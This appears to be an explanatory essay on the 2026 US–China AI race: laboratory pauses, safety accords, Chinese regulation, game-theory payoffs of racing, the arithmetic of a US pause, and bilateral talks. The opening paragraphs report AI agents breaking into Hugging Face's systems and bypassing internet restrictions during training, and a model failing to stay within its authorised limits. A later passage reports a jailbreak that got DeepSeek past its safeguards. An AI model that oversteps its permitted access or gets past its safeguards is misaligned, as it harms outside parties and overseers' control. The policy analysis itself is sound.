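US laboratories stopped some of their work several times in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

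OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

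These firms believed they were in a race and stopped anyway, so the belief doesn't rule out caution. But they mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, and a firm whose models attack outsiders has to worry about lawsuits and investigations as well as safety. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would also use up only about 7% of a seven-month lead.

Firms would give up more in a planned slowdown. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither firm promised to slow down alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had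 delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model it doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from going faster as it did before. It could still reduce the danger in other ways. For example, if every laboratory raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%.

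### Chinese safety rules and practice

Companies in China have to follow AI rules too, although people who want fewer US rules sometimes talk as if Chinese firms had none. Since August 2023, China has required developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the government before a public launch. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is meant to refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

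Some rules clearly burden firms. In July 2026, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as new rules on such services approached. Chinese firms have stayed within months of the frontier under China's regulatory system, which is evidence against the idea that any regulation would make a country lose the race.

But most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. They have little to do with whether an AI system might escape human control. The September 2025 revision of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss loss of control, but firms don't have to follow it. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

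Outside assessments have rated Chinese firms' safety practices poorly. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the US models tested. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai an F in its July 2025 safety index. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. The index relies heavily on what companies publish about their safety work, so it may underrate firms that deal mainly with regulators.

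Open weights add another problem, because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded, and anyone can retrain it to remove its refusals. American firms that release their weights have the same problem.

### Why some people think democracies must lead

Some supporters of a US lead care about safety and argue that a country can be careful only if it has a comfortable lead. The formula D / e implies the same. For example, the United States could spend a year on safety and still be ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two weeks.

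Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the US to use such a lead to negotiate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his proposal to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety standards and limits on the spread of the technology. Amodei hopes that democracies could turn superior AI into a "durable advantage".

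China might not wait for that offer. If its leaders expect to negotiate only after they have lost, they have a reason to speed up now or to sabotage the American effort. To accept the offer, they would also have to trust a much stronger United States to keep its promises.

It is also unclear whether a leader would use its lead to be more cautious. US firms have been months ahead of Chinese firms since 2023, and the pauses they have described in detail lasted weeks. Those who think a lead helps safety can reply that the dangerous stage hasn't arrived and that firms should keep their lead in reserve until it does. But even with a lead over China, a US firm that slowed down could lose ground to other US firms, as Anthropic could to OpenAI.

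*Against racing to AGI* opposes racing but sets out another argument for it. To learn how to make highly capable models safe, researchers may need such models both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing capability research also slows safety research, and a pause helps safety less than it seems to. Gan instead assumes in his model that safety knowledge grows by the same amount each month, however capable AI models are. His case for a long slowdown depends heavily on this assumption, which is one of the main points on which the two sides disagree.

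### Why others think racing endangers everyone

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race creates three dangers for the United States: it might lose, it might provoke a war, or AI might escape human control whoever wins. War could become more likely if governments hand nuclear decisions to AI to save time, or if each side misjudges the other's strength because AI is harder to count than missiles. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

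The probability of loss of control is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

*Against racing to AGI* illustrates the disagreement with a table of payoffs. In the case for racing, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Each country then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

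The result changes if racing is dangerous enough. The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, but if we treat them as real values and add a 50% chance that racing ends in a catastrophe worth 0, racing alone is worth 2 and a race between the two countries is worth 1.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Each country now does best by copying the other. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, and race if it thinks the chance is lower. Two countries that would both rather avoid a race can therefore end up in one because each believes the other will race.

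If the chance of catastrophe is only 10%, racing alone is worth 3.6, and racing is again the better choice in every case. So the two sides may disagree more about the size of the risk than about how rivals behave. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but considers this certainty implausible and argues that a country can influence what its opponent does.

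### Would a pause give China the lead?

If US firms stopped improving their models for a year and Chinese firms carried on at their usual pace, a seven-month lag would become a five-month lead. But Chinese firms rely partly on studying and distilling American models, so they would probably slow down too:

remaining US lead = starting lead − (length of pause × Chinese speed)

Chinese speed here means progress during the pause as a share of the normal rate. With a starting lead of seven months, the results are:

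| Chinese speed | After a one-year pause | After a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | China leads by 5 months | China leads by 17 months |
| 50% | US leads by 1 month | China leads by 5 months |
| 25% | US leads by 4 months | US leads by 1 month |

If China is about seven months behind, the US would keep its lead through a one-year pause only if Chinese progress fell below 58% of its normal rate, and through a two-year pause only if it fell below 29%. The one-year threshold would be 33% if China is four months behind and 75% if it is nine months behind.

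Nobody has measured how much Chinese firms would slow during a US pause, but a rough estimate can be made with the model that assumes fivefold yearly growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency. In that model, compute accounts for about 59% of progress, so Chinese firms could almost catch up within a year through compute growth alone, even if they found no better methods. If export controls held their compute growth to threefold a year, they would progress at about 41% of the model's full rate. The US would then still be about two months ahead after one year but nearly three months behind after two. Methods that Chinese firms invented themselves would help them catch up sooner.

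If American firms paused, Chinese firms' progress would probably slow as they ran out of better American models to copy. American firms could keep installing chips and doing safety research during the pause. They would then resume with more compute than before, so they might regain a lead they had lost in the rankings.

On these assumptions, a pause of a few weeks or months would do little harm to the US position. A one-year pause would use up most or all of the US lead, and after two years China would probably be ahead unless it had paused too. These estimates are for all US firms pausing together. If only OpenAI paused for a year, Anthropic or Google would overtake it long before a Chinese firm caught up.

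### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A long pause would therefore need an agreement with China, and the two governments have begun to talk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first dialogue on AI shortly before the September summit. At the White House, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control", according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, because Xi could want human control without accepting a limit on speed.

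The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If they do, each could learn about dangerous behavior the other has found. But test results can also show how capable an AI system is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, knowing this can make the race more dangerous.

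Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese firms. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He once said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and once said it covered major operations, a difference that could matter a great deal for drones. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

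Trump has also softened his public position somewhat. According to HuffPost Greece, he told NBC that he and Xi had agreed during his visit to China that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said in the same interview that US laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A limit on speed would also be harder to check than an incident channel, because inspectors would have to know where each side kept its chips and what it used them for. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
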